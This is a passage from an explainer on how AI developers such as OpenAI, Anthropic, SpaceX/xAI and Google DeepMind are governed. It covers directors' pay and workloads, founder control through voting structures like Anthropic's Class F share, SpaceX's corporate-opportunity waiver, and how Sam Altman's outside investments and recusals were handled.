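At 260 hours a year, OpenAI's $140,000 fee works out to about $540 an hour. The fee is less than half the average for outside directors at S&P 500 companies, which was about $327,000 in 2024, more than half of it in shares, according to the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart. OpenAI's fee can hardly matter to someone with Taylor's or D'Angelo's wealth, though it could matter more to a professor.

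The charity itself paid these eight people nothing. All of their reported pay, about $971,000 in total, came from related organizations, the businesses that the charity's board was supposed to control. This source is more awkward than the amount. The arrangement is common in groups of companies, and managers could not simply stop the payments because the board supervises those businesses. Still, the separation would be clearer if the charity paid its own directors.

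These figures are for 2024, the year before OpenAI's restructuring, so they exclude pay for seats on the board of OpenAI Group. They also exclude newer directors, such as the bank chiefs David Vélez and Robin Vince. Summers has since left the board, and Simo left it to become an OpenAI executive.

### Cash, shares or neither

A fixed cash fee doesn't change with the company's value. It affects a director's judgment mainly because the director wants to keep it, which may discourage arguments with whoever decides on reappointment. Shares give a director a reason to care about the company's long-term success, and shareholders generally like directors to own some, but they also mean that a director can lose money by being cautious. If a director holds $1 million in shares and delaying a model would cut the share price by 10%, the delay would cost that director $100,000.

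At a fast-growing developer, shares can soon be worth far more than the cash fee. Kahn reported that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. By late October, its expected valuation at listing was $1.5 trillion. Shares worth $200,000 at the May valuation would have been worth about $311,000 on paper at the October one, ignoring any new shares issued. SpaceX's outside directors are mostly investors, so their firms' holdings probably matter far more to them than any fee.

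Paying directors in shares ties them to shareholders' financial interests, which Anthropic gave as one reason for creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, whom the prospectus calls "financially disinterested", receive only a fee.

This means that caution by the company does not directly cost the trustees money, though it may cost the directors they elect, who may own shares. It also removes a financial reason to work hard, because a trustee who neglects the job loses no money when the company does badly. The arrangement therefore relies on conscience, reputation and the other trustees. Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees serve one-year terms so that their peers frequently reassess them. A trustee who wants to keep the fee must therefore satisfy the other trustees more than the company, although the trustees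 have to consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments.

Even an overseer who is barred from owning shares has a financial interest in being liked at the company if they hope for a senior job there, which could be worth much more than a director's fee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went straight from the trust to an executive post at Anthropic in August 2026, and Simo made a similar move from OpenAI's board in 2025. Nothing suggests that either of them was lenient with management beforehand. Companies could reduce this risk by requiring a gap of a year or two before such moves, as some governments do for officials who join firms they used to regulate.

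### Limits on the number of boards

American law sets no general limit on how many boards a person may join, but large investors and proxy advisers (firms that recommend how shareholders should vote) press directors to limit the number. In their 2025 US guidelines, the two main advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, generally opposed directors who sat on more than five listed companies' boards.

ISS and Glass Lewis were both stricter about people with a full-time executive job. Besides the board of their own company, ISS accepted a chief executive sitting on up to two listed boards, while Glass Lewis accepted only one such board. The investment firm BlackRock allowed most directors a total of four listed boards, and serving executives of listed companies a total of two.

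These limits leave out much of the work described so far because they cover only listed companies. Seats on the two OpenAI boards and on Anthropic's trust do not count. Liddell was also a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private energy company, when Anthropic announced his appointment, and that seat does not count either. Narasimhan's seat at Anthropic began to count only when the company listed in November 2026. It uses up the whole allowance Glass Lewis gives the head of a listed company.

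Investors normally enforce the limits by voting against the re-election of directors who exceed them, but outside investors do not have enough votes to remove a director at Anthropic, SpaceX or OpenAI Group. The boards and the trustees therefore have to judge for themselves whether a candidate has enough time.

### Do busy directors oversee worse?

Researchers have studied this question for decades, mostly by counting directorships at listed companies. *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani, 2006) examined 508 large American companies from 1989 to 1995 and defined a board as busy if at least half of its outside directors held three or more directorships. Companies with busy boards were less profitable and had lower market value relative to the book value of their assets.

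Their most relevant finding is that the link between poor results and replacing the chief executive was weaker at companies with busy boards. Boards whose outside directors were independent but busy responded to poor results no more strongly than boards dominated by insiders. Investors seem to have noticed, since share prices tended to rise when a busy outside director left. When an additional seat made a director busy, share prices tended to fall at the other companies where that person was a director.

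Comparisons between companies cannot establish that busy directors caused the poor results. For example, a struggling company might find it hard to attract directors with time to spare. *Too Busy to Mind the Business?* (Stephen Ferris, Murali Jagannathan and Adam Pritchard, 2003) had been more favorable, finding that people with several directorships did not avoid committee work and that their companies were no more likely to face securities fraud lawsuits.

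Later researchers looked for events that changed directors' workloads for reasons unrelated to the company under study. In *Distracted Directors*, Antonio Falato, Dalida Kadyrzhanova and Ugur Lel (2014) used the deaths of directors and chief executives. After a death, some of the surviving directors have to take on more committee work, which leaves them less time for the other boards they sit on. Share prices at those other companies fell if the death had added to their director's workload, but not if it hadn't. The effect was larger for directors who were already busy and for those with important roles on the board.

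*Busy Directors and Firm Performance* (Roie Hauser, 2018) studied the opposite change. When one company takes over another, the target's directors often all lose their seats. Profitability and market value relative to book value then rose at the other companies where they remained directors, and they became more likely to join the committees that monitor management. Together with the study of deaths, this is fairly convincing evidence that time matters and that busy directors are not just a symptom of weak companies.

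How far this applies to AI developers depends partly on what counts as busy. The 2006 definition does not count a full-time job elsewhere as a directorship, so neither Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, nor Kolter, a professor, would be busy unless he held more board seats. Running a drug company surely takes more time than sitting on two extra boards, so the definition probably understates the demands on many of the people who oversee AI developers.

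The mechanism in *Distracted Directors* carries over more easily, because a vacancy creates extra work for the remaining members whether or not anyone has died. Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026, and the board still had an empty seat in October. The trust had two vacancies before Christopher Stubbs joined. A crisis at a director's main employer could have the same effect.

The outcomes in these studies are harder to apply to AI developers. All of the studies measure directors' performance by profits, share prices, lawsuits or the dismissal of chief executives, and none measures whether a board noticed a danger to the public. A board that delayed a risky but profitable model might look worse on the financial measures while doing its safety work well. The result on dismissals is closer to what people want from overseers of AI, but it doesn't apply to SpaceX, where only holders of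 the shares that Musk controls can remove him.

Busy directors may also bring benefits that offset some of the lost time. *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2013) found that busy boards were common among companies that had recently sold shares to the public for the first time, and were associated with higher company value. The paper's explanation is that directors advise managers as well as monitor them. Newly listed companies have little experience of public markets and need a lot of advice, which well-connected people with several board seats are good at giving.

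Anthropic and SpaceX are both newly listed, and the argument fits some of their appointments. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, ran Netflix for over 25 years and has served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg, so he knows a lot about managing a large listed technology company. But the same study found the smallest benefits among the Forbes 500, a list of the largest American companies, which probably need more monitoring and less advice. Anthropic, with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, was larger than nearly all of them on the day it listed. Safety oversight is also mainly monitoring, so experience like Hastings's is a better reason to put a busy person on the board than on its safety committee.

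## What happens when a founder works part-time or steps back?

Founders have no special legal status. Their formal power comes from a management job, a board seat or voting shares, and they can give up one of these while keeping the others. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, left day-to-day work there and became an informal adviser. The three differ greatly in how much they can still decide.

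### Running several companies at once

SpaceX told investors in its May 2026 prospectus that Musk "does not devote his full time and attention" to its businesses. Musk is also chief executive of Tesla and is involved in Neuralink, which makes brain implants, and The Boring Company, which digs tunnels, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done*.

Even very long hours leave Musk limited time for each of his businesses. If he worked 80 hours a week, spent 10 of them on the smaller companies and split the rest equally between Tesla and SpaceX, SpaceX would get 35 hours, about the same as from an ordinary full-time employee. SpaceX owns xAI, but it also makes rockets, sells satellite internet access and owns the social network X. If AI took a third of Musk's time at SpaceX, it would get less than 12 hours a week. That is more than twice the time OpenAI reported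 for its outside directors, but very little for the person with the final say over an AI developer.

SpaceX also told investors that Musk was the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success" and warned that losing him could significantly disrupt its management, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk*. The company has no key-person insurance that would pay out if Musk died or could no longer work.

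Boards often use pay to hold an executive's attention. In January 2026 SpaceX awarded Musk a billion restricted shares, which he earns in stages only if the company reaches certain market values and a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. Another 300 million shares replaced an earlier award from xAI and depend partly on building enormous data centers in space. To earn the Mars award, Musk must still be employed at SpaceX when the board certifies that he has met the targets (*Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*), but an executive can meet that condition while spending most of the week elsewhere.

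A similar gap came up in a Tesla shareholder lawsuit, *Tornetta v. Musk*. In 2024, the Delaware Court of Chancery asked why Tesla's board had put no conditions on Musk's time in his 2018 pay package if it wanted to keep him focused on the company. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, so Musk did not lose the pay for lack of such conditions.

A founder's other companies can also create problems for the developer directly. In 2024 Musk refused to obey Brazilian court orders to suspend accounts on X, which SpaceX did not yet own. Brazil's Supreme Court then froze the assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, and the government eventually seized $3.3 million from Starlink and X. SpaceX's outside directors had no authority over X at the time, so they could not have settled the dispute. SpaceX's prospectus lists similar seizures as a future risk.

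### What SpaceX's corporate-opportunity waiver allows

Company law normally bars directors and officers from taking for themselves business opportunities that belong to the company. The classic American case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth, president of the candy company Loft, acquired control of Pepsi-Cola for himself and used Loft's money and staff to build it up. The Delaware Supreme Court made Guth hand the Pepsi shares to Loft. Courts now ask, among other things, whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, and whether taking it put the director's interests in conflict with the company's.

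Texas and Delaware let a company give up in advance its claim to specified kinds of business opportunities. SpaceX has done this in its charter for certain opportunities that come to Musk and some other directors. Musk and his affiliates, which include Tesla, may also own businesses that compete with SpaceX.

For example, suppose the owner of a start-up that designs AI chips offers to sell it to Musk for $2 billion. SpaceX needs chips and can afford it, and the start-up would be worth $3 billion to any buyer.

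1. **Without a waiver,** Musk would have to tell SpaceX's board about the offer. Directors with no interest in the deal would decide whether SpaceX should buy the start-up, and Musk could buy it himself if they declined.
2. If Musk bought it without telling the board, SpaceX could sue. A court could order him to hand over the start-up or the profit from it.
3. **With a waiver that covers the deal,** Musk could buy the start-up through another company without telling SpaceX's board. SpaceX would have no claim to it.

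If Musk owned, say, 40% of SpaceX's shares and SpaceX bought the start-up, his part of the $1 billion gain would be $400 million and the other shareholders' part would be $600 million. If he bought the start-up alone, he would gain the full $1 billion. He would therefore have a strong financial reason to take the deal elsewhere, even if the chips were more useful inside SpaceX.

A waiver does not let a founder use the company's money, staff or confidential information for the other business. Many waivers also exclude opportunities offered to a founder expressly as a director or officer of the company. If Musk's new start-up later sold chips to SpaceX, the usual rules on conflicted deals and their disclosure would still apply.

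There is a reasonable argument for waivers when someone runs two companies with overlapping interests. Without one, Musk might owe the same chip deal to both SpaceX and Tesla and be unable to satisfy both. In 2024, some Tesla shareholders sued Musk in Delaware over this kind of problem, alleging that by founding xAI he had taken an AI business that belonged to Tesla. Venture investors on boards often want waivers too, because they see many deals and could not do their main job if they had to offer each one to every company they help oversee.

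A waiver also affects safety oversight. If Musk started a new AI project outside SpaceX, SpaceX's directors would have no vote on how it was run and no right to see its safety tests. They could object to the time he spent on it, but he controls the votes that elect them.

Musk has an interest on both sides of the deals between SpaceX and Tesla, though these are less one-sided than the example because both companies take part. Terafab is a planned chip factory that would supply Tesla's robots and cars as well as SpaceX's computers in orbit, and Macrohard is a joint project to build AI agents that can do a company's office work. When SpaceX filed its prospectus in May, the two companies had not settled the financial terms of either project or who would own the inventions. They had only a "general framework" for Terafab, which did not oblige Tesla to stay in the project.

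Musk's companies already do a lot of business with each other. Electrek reports that in 2025 SpaceX bought $144 million of goods and services from Tesla, up from $4 million in 2024. xAI, then a separate company, bought $506 million, mainly large batteries for its data centers. Musk runs both Tesla and xAI, and a higher price for these batteries benefits Tesla at xAI's expense. Musk's 2018 exit from OpenAI's board and Sam Altman's outside investments raise related questions about divided loyalty.

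### Giving up the chief executive's job

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Google announced the August 2026 changes in a post by Sundar Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Pichai is chief executive of both Google and its parent, Alphabet.

In 2021 Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, and he led it alongside Google DeepMind. This is a milder case of divided time than Musk's, because Isomorphic also belongs to the Alphabet group, so Alphabet's shareholders still benefit from much of his work on drug design. But Isomorphic has had outside investors since 2025, so the two companies' interests are not identical. If they competed for scarce computing power, for example, someone at Alphabet without a stake in either side would need to decide.

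The founder of a subsidiary depends on the parent company for authority. DeepMind's founders have no special shares that let them choose its management, and Alphabet can reorganize the laboratory without their consent. They spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. When Hassabis gave up the top post, he lost the formal powers that came with it. Any influence he has beyond his current duties depends on whether Pichai and the researchers choose to listen to him.

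Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in December 2019 but remained directors and kept shares that carry ten votes each. Together they have more than half of Alphabet's votes, so they can still replace its board, which gives them ultimate control of its subsidiary Google DeepMind. Brin returned to technical work on Gemini after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but he did not take back an executive title.

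When a founder with wide responsibilities steps back as chief executive, the company has to reassign each of them. For instance, someone must take over the final decision on releasing a model, and staff need to know whether the founder can still overrule that person. If staff keep going to the founder out of habit, the new chief executive will be accountable for choices the founder is making.

### Leaving management with an advisory title or a board seat

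Fidji Simo, Yang and Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of the app-building company Builder.ai, all left senior jobs but kept a connection to their companies. Simo was an executive at OpenAI, not a founder, but her case is a useful comparison because founders and executives can both take the same kind of part-time title.

| Person | Earlier job | Position after stepping back | Vote on the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
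| **Fidji Simo** | OpenAI executive in charge of its products | Part-time adviser | No |
| **Greg Yang** | Co-founder of xAI | Informal adviser | No |
| **Sachin Dev Duggal** | Founder and chief executive of Builder.ai | Director | Yes |

An agreement normally sets out a part-time adviser's work, pay and confidentiality duties. It can also state which systems the adviser can access and when the arrangement ends. This helps protect both sides, especially when the adviser used to run a large part of the business and still knows its plans. OpenAI's managers can ignore Simo's advice, and they are responsible for the result.

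Yang announced in January 2026 that he was stepping back from xAI because of illness and would advise it informally. An informal role suits someone who cannot promise regular hours, but colleagues can less easily tell whether a message from the co-founder is a suggestion or an instruction. This matters less in Yang's case because Musk was firmly in charge, but a former chief executive advising informally could have a lot of influence with no duty to study the papers or attend meetings.

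UK law partly addresses this problem. If a company's directors are accustomed to acting on someone's instructions, that person can count as a "shadow director" and owe duties to the company without having the title. People who only give professional advice do not count. It is difficult to prove that directors regularly follow a founder's instructions, particularly if the founder gives them in private conversations.

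The London company Builder.ai replaced Duggal as chief executive in February 2025, but he kept his seat on the board. The new management sharply lowered the sales figures that the company had given investors. In May, a lender seized most of the company's cash, and Builder.ai announced that it was entering insolvency.

The failure came only about three months after Duggal stepped down, and its causes were older, so it does not show that keeping him on the board did harm. It does illustrate how, at any company, new managers may have to report on past results to a board that includes the person who was in charge at the time. That person can see the board's papers but has a personal interest in what the review finds. The board can deal with this by giving the review to a committee that excludes the founder.

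### How Anthropic's founders keep control

Anthropic's founders still work at the company, but its prospectus includes rules for what happens as they leave. The most important rules concern the single Class F share, which the founders own through a holding company called Founder LLC. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the general votes, and Anthropic cannot dilute that percentage by issuing new stock.

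The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders' pressure. The founders had no extra voting power before. Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026) notes that the arrangement was in place by the time Anthropic listed.

The holding company's seven members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. A majority decides how to vote the share, so any four members can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the publicly traded Class A shares, so the other shareholders would effectively decide the matter.

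Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental products team. The company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. But according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026), he is not a member of Founder LLC. He therefore has no say in how it votes, even though some of its seven members could later do much less at the company than he does.

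A founder can lose membership of the holding company by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause" (usually serious misconduct), according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan. The report does not list going part-time. A founder who cut back to one day a week could apparently keep the same vote as the chief executive, unless the holding company's agreement treats such a large reduction as quitting.

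As members leave, the remaining ones gain influence. The table assumes that nobody replaces those who leave and that decisions still need a majority of the current members.

| Members left | Votes needed to direct the share | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | 4 | No tie if everyone votes for or against |
| **6** | 4 | A 3–3 tie would leave the decision to other shareholders |
| **5** | 3 | Three people can direct 50.1% of the votes |
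| **4** | 3 | A 2–2 tie is possible |
| **3** | 2 | Two people can direct 50.1% of the votes |
| **2 or fewer, for 90 days** | None | The share lapses |

Dina reports that the founders can name ranked successors to replace them and keep the successors' names confidential. According to the Reuters report, successors count towards the minimum of three members needed to keep the share from lapsing. After all seven founders have gone, their control could therefore pass to successors whom the public shareholders did not choose and may not have known about in advance. If successors can name their own successors, the share might never lapse.

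Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through the Class F share, and the trust to run it once enough of them leave. He seems right about the founders, provided that they stay united. Whether the trust would then take over depends on the founders' successors. The trust elects most of the directors either way, but it would have a strong rival for influence as long as the founders or their chosen replacements control most of the ordinary votes.

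### How small can the founders' financial stake become?

Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. He also reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders together therefore own about 10% of Anthropic but control at least 50.1% of the general votes.

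Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charitable causes. They can revoke the pledge, according to Huxiu's account of the prospectus. If they honor it, their combined stake would fall to about 2%, but they would lose no votes. Lichtenberg writes that each founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. If all seven did so, they would control the company while owning about 0.2% of it.

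The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have warned that people who control a company with a small stake bear little of the cost of bad decisions. If the founders made a mistake that cost Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion, they would bear $1 billion of the loss with a 10% stake, but only $20 million with 0.2%. The founders might also keep their power for too long because they enjoy it, even when someone else could run the company better.

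A small stake could be an advantage in safety decisions. Founders would lose less money by delaying a profitable but dangerous model, so they would have less financial reason to release it. The argument for giving the trustees no shares is similar. But a small stake doesn't give founders good judgment, and they may still want to gain prestige or beat a rival for reasons unrelated to money.

### Should founders keep their influence?

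The best argument for keeping founders involved is that they know the business far better than a typical outside director does. Someone who has trained several generations of models may notice an odd test result that a banker with ten hours to read the report would probably miss. Founders also remember why the company adopted a policy and which alternatives it rejected. Losing all of them at once could leave the board relying on newer managers who don't know this history.

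Founders with secure control can also turn down profits without worrying that shareholders will replace them. Anthropic says it chose not to develop image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. Investors who wanted more revenue might have pushed for those products. The company describes its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have stayed together for over five years.

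But founder control lets founders act on their own judgment, which can change, so it doesn't guarantee any particular safety commitment. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could be catastrophic unless it had adequate safeguards. It later dropped the firm commitment, and Kaplan, one of the seven founders, argued that stopping training would not help, according to Huxiu. The decision may have been right, since a developer that stops alone could fall behind less careful rivals. But outsiders who bought shares because of the original promise had no way to enforce it.

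Financial research offers some support for founder control. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, investors accept weak voting rights more readily at a company they badly want to own, so promising companies may find it easier to adopt these structures. Three years is also too short to show what happens when founders lose interest or retire, and share prices do not measure safety.

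Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the benefits of a founder's control tend to fade as the business changes and the founder's knowledge becomes dated. This could happen quickly in AI. A founder who stopped technical work two years ago would have no direct experience of training the current models but could still control the shareholder vote. Bebchuk and Kastiel recommend that special voting rights expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

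Anthropic's rules address part of this problem, because a founder who quits loses the vote, whereas Page and Brin kept theirs when they left management at Alphabet. But the Class F share has no fixed expiry date, and a founder who becomes less active without leaving could keep full influence. A simple improvement would be to suspend a founder's vote after, say, a year of working less than half-time, with exceptions for illness and parental leave. Anthropic could also publish successors' names before they take over, so that shareholders and regulators could check them for conflicts of interest.

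## How are directors' and founders' conflicts of interest handled?

A director or founder with a conflict usually discloses the interest, colleagues without a stake review it, and the conflicted person stays out of the decision. For a large deal, the board may also hire a valuer or set up a special committee. Listed companies must publicly disclose some of these deals. As a last resort, the person sells the holding or resigns. Sam Altman's investments are the best-documented case at an AI developer, largely because Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought details into open court in May 2026.

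### Finding out what people own

Directors and senior executives normally fill in an annual questionnaire about their shareholdings, outside jobs, loans and close relatives' interests. The company's lawyers compare the answers with its lists of suppliers, customers and investors. This identifies stable and obvious ties, such as a seat on a supplier's board. But the answers go out of date, so someone who fills in the form in January and buys shares in a chip start-up in March has to report the purchase separately. Indirect holdings are easy to miss, because an investor in a venture fund may not know every company the fund has invested in. The lawyers also can't check a holding against a deal that one team is still discussing informally.

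OpenAI's early arrangements were loose. Its *Schedule O*, part of its tax return for 2018, describes how it enforced its conflict policy: the chief operating officer sent a yearly reminder and answered questions. OpenAI reported much the same for 2021, except that the corporate secretary gave the reminder. The directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 knew little about his start-up investments. Some felt that this made it impossible to assess how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

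In March 2024 OpenAI announced that its new board had strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The announcement gave no details of the policy, but OpenAI's 2024 tax return gives a few. Directors and officers must disclose any potential conflict. Every year they must also complete a disclosure form and acknowledge that the policy binds them and that they are complying with it. The audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, oversees the process.

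That is a clear improvement, since independent directors can question a chief executive more freely than a manager can. However, OpenAI stated in the same return that it makes such documents public only as the law requires. Outsiders therefore don't know when the policy requires someone to sell a holding, or whether recusal covers negotiations as well as the final vote.

### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

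Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator before leading OpenAI. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from June 2024, counted his holdings, worth at least $2.8 billion, in more than 400 companies. He has no direct equity in OpenAI.

At the trial, Musk's lawyers showed a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. The values in the table are for the end of 2025 and come from Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

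| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helion Energy** | Fusion power | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future energy supply; talks on a larger deal in 2026 |
| **Stripe** | Payments software | $633 million | Processes payments |
| **Retro Biosciences** | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million | Joint research |
| **Cerebras** | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
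| **Reddit** | Online forums | Sold by the end of 2025; worth over $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | May 2024 content partnership |

The other four were Lattice, which makes software for managing staff; Humane, a device maker; Software Applications, an AI software company; and Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs.

A contract's size is a poor guide to how serious a conflict is. The Cerebras deal is worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake in the company is less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. His stake in Helion makes up more than 40% of that fortune, so a decision affecting Helion could noticeably change his wealth.

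Altman's investments can also create conflicts of interest for his colleagues. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If Altman stepped aside from a decision and Brockman took over, Brockman could therefore have a similar interest. His stake in OpenAI, worth nearly $30 billion, gives him a much stronger reason to protect OpenAI than to favour those investments, but the directors would still need to know about both interests.

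### When does recusal begin?

After a director or founder discloses an interest in a deal, directors with no stake in it decide whether the interest matters and what that person may still do. Their review can catch a conflict that the person thought was harmless. It works less well if the reviewers owe their seats to that person or don't want to offend them.

A strict recusal begins with the first discussion of a deal. One that covers only the vote is weak because much can happen beforehand, as Altman's testimony about Helion and Reddit shows.

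Altman first invested in Helion in 2015 and chaired its board until recently, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. When the two companies signed an agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign. His recusal came after he had proposed the relationship and recommended Helion to the people who would judge it, though a chief executive may reasonably suggest a supplier he knows well.

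Accounts differ on Altman's role in the Reddit deal. OpenAI said in a 2024 blog post that he did not lead the talks. In court, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in spearheading them. Altman replied, "I had other people in the room with me", and said that the board was to approve any final terms. He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal". His answer implies that he took part in at least some of the negotiations and left the approval to others. Delaware's safe harbor for conflicted deals can allow this if the directors who approve the deal know about it. But most people would assume that an executive who had recused himself took no part in the negotiations.

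### What recusal changes, in numbers

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive owns 8% of a chip supplier. Winning a contract with the developer would raise the supplier's value by $500 million, so the chief executive would gain $40 million. A rival supplier offers equally good chips for $60 million less.

If the chief executive also owns 1% of the developer, choosing the more expensive chips costs him about $600,000 through those shares, far less than the $40 million gain. If he owns no shares in the developer, he doesn't bear that loss. Having no equity in the developer therefore removes one conflict of interest but can make another worse.

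Now suppose the board has seven members, including the chief executive. If the other six split evenly, his vote passes the contract by 4 to 3, and without him it fails on a tie. With any other split, his recusal makes no difference to the result. Boards rarely vote so closely, because directors usually settle their disagreements beforehand. Most of the chief executive's influence comes at other stages:

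| Stage | What the chief executive could do | Does missing the vote prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy** | Decide that the developer needs the type of chip this supplier makes | No |
| **Staff** | Choose the manager who compares the bids, and set that manager's bonus | No |
| **Information** | Decide which test results and rival offers the board sees | No |
| **Approval** | Vote for the contract | Yes |
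| **After signing** | Excuse late deliveries or support a renewal | No |

A fuller recusal would deal with more of these problems. The manager comparing the bids could report to the board's chair for this project, and disinterested directors could set the manager's bonus and approve any later changes to the contract. The directors could also read the rival's offer themselves, and would then see the $60 million difference.

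Strategy is much harder to separate from a chief executive's conflicts of interest, because the chief executive of an AI developer can't stay out of every decision about how much computing power to buy or which kinds of chips the models will need. The manager comparing the bids will also go back to working for the chief executive when the project ends, and may keep that in mind during the comparison.

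Employees may keep quiet without being told to. According to press reports that the House committee cites, some at OpenAI were "unnerved" by Altman's proposal that OpenAI invest in Helion, and they avoided a Slack channel about the investment because they worried their comments might end up in court. If the people who understand a deal best stop writing down their doubts, disinterested directors lose some of the information they need to judge it.

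### Independent valuation and special committees

Under that proposal, OpenAI would have invested roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. Investors had previously valued Helion at $5.4 billion. The company has no revenue and is still trying to build the first fusion power plant.

If Altman's $1.7 billion stake reflects the $5.4 billion valuation, he owned about 31% of Helion. At a $35 billion valuation, the same shares would have been worth about $11 billion, a paper gain of more than $9 billion. OpenAI would have bought only about 1.4% of the company, but its purchase would have set a new price for everyone else's shares. The House committee is investigating whether companies use such investments to inflate valuations.

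An independent valuer can tell a board whether a price falls within a reasonable range. This is useful for a business with steady profits or many similar competitors. For a fusion company without revenue, the range may be so wide that both $5 billion and $35 billion look defensible under different assumptions. The valuer also answers only the question the board asks, so an opinion that $35 billion is a fair price would not settle whether OpenAI should invest in fusion.

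A special committee of disinterested directors can consider that question if it has its own advisers and the power to refuse. Its main weakness is that it usually starts work after management has chosen the deal, so it may compare the deal only with doing nothing. The committee can reduce this problem by asking for other offers before it negotiates.

OpenAI turned down the Helion investment, which suggests that its controls, or at least its other leaders, could resist a proposal from Altman. But it also agreed a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, about as much as 50 large nuclear reactors produce. Helion has used that deal to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Altman could therefore benefit from OpenAI's reputation as a customer even though OpenAI bought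 no shares. A review that considered only whether the electricity price was fair to OpenAI would miss this benefit.

### What public disclosure and official inquiries have added

Disclosure lets people outside the company check the board's judgment, but the existing rules leave large gaps. In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether the charity had done business with its officers or directors, or with companies they controlled. That was the year of the Reddit partnership and the first Helion agreement. The answer can still be correct, because the question covers only the charity's own transactions, and OpenAI's commercial businesses made the deals. The question also counts a company as controlled only if insiders own more than 35% of it, and even Altman's Helion stake was apparently below that.

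The most detailed public list of Altman's relevant holdings came from Musk's lawsuit, which sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the dismissal was not a ruling that OpenAI had handled each conflict well.

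In a letter dated May 8, the House committee gave OpenAI two weeks to provide all its policies on directors' and officers' conflicts since 2015 and all documents about the audit committee that reviews them. It also asked OpenAI for a briefing on how it identifies and prevents conflicts. Publishing the current policy would answer much of this and reveal little of commercial value.

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings, to examine OpenAI's listing documents with particular care. They argued that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). Funds that track a stock index have to buy shares in the companies in that index, so a pension manager who distrusts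 OpenAI's controls on conflicts of interest might have to own its shares anyway.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed draft listing documents confidentially in June. SEC staff can question the company about the drafts, but the public can't see them until the company files publicly, at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, has asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose its governance risks and what they could cost investors. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), the coalition noted that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from more valuable companies.

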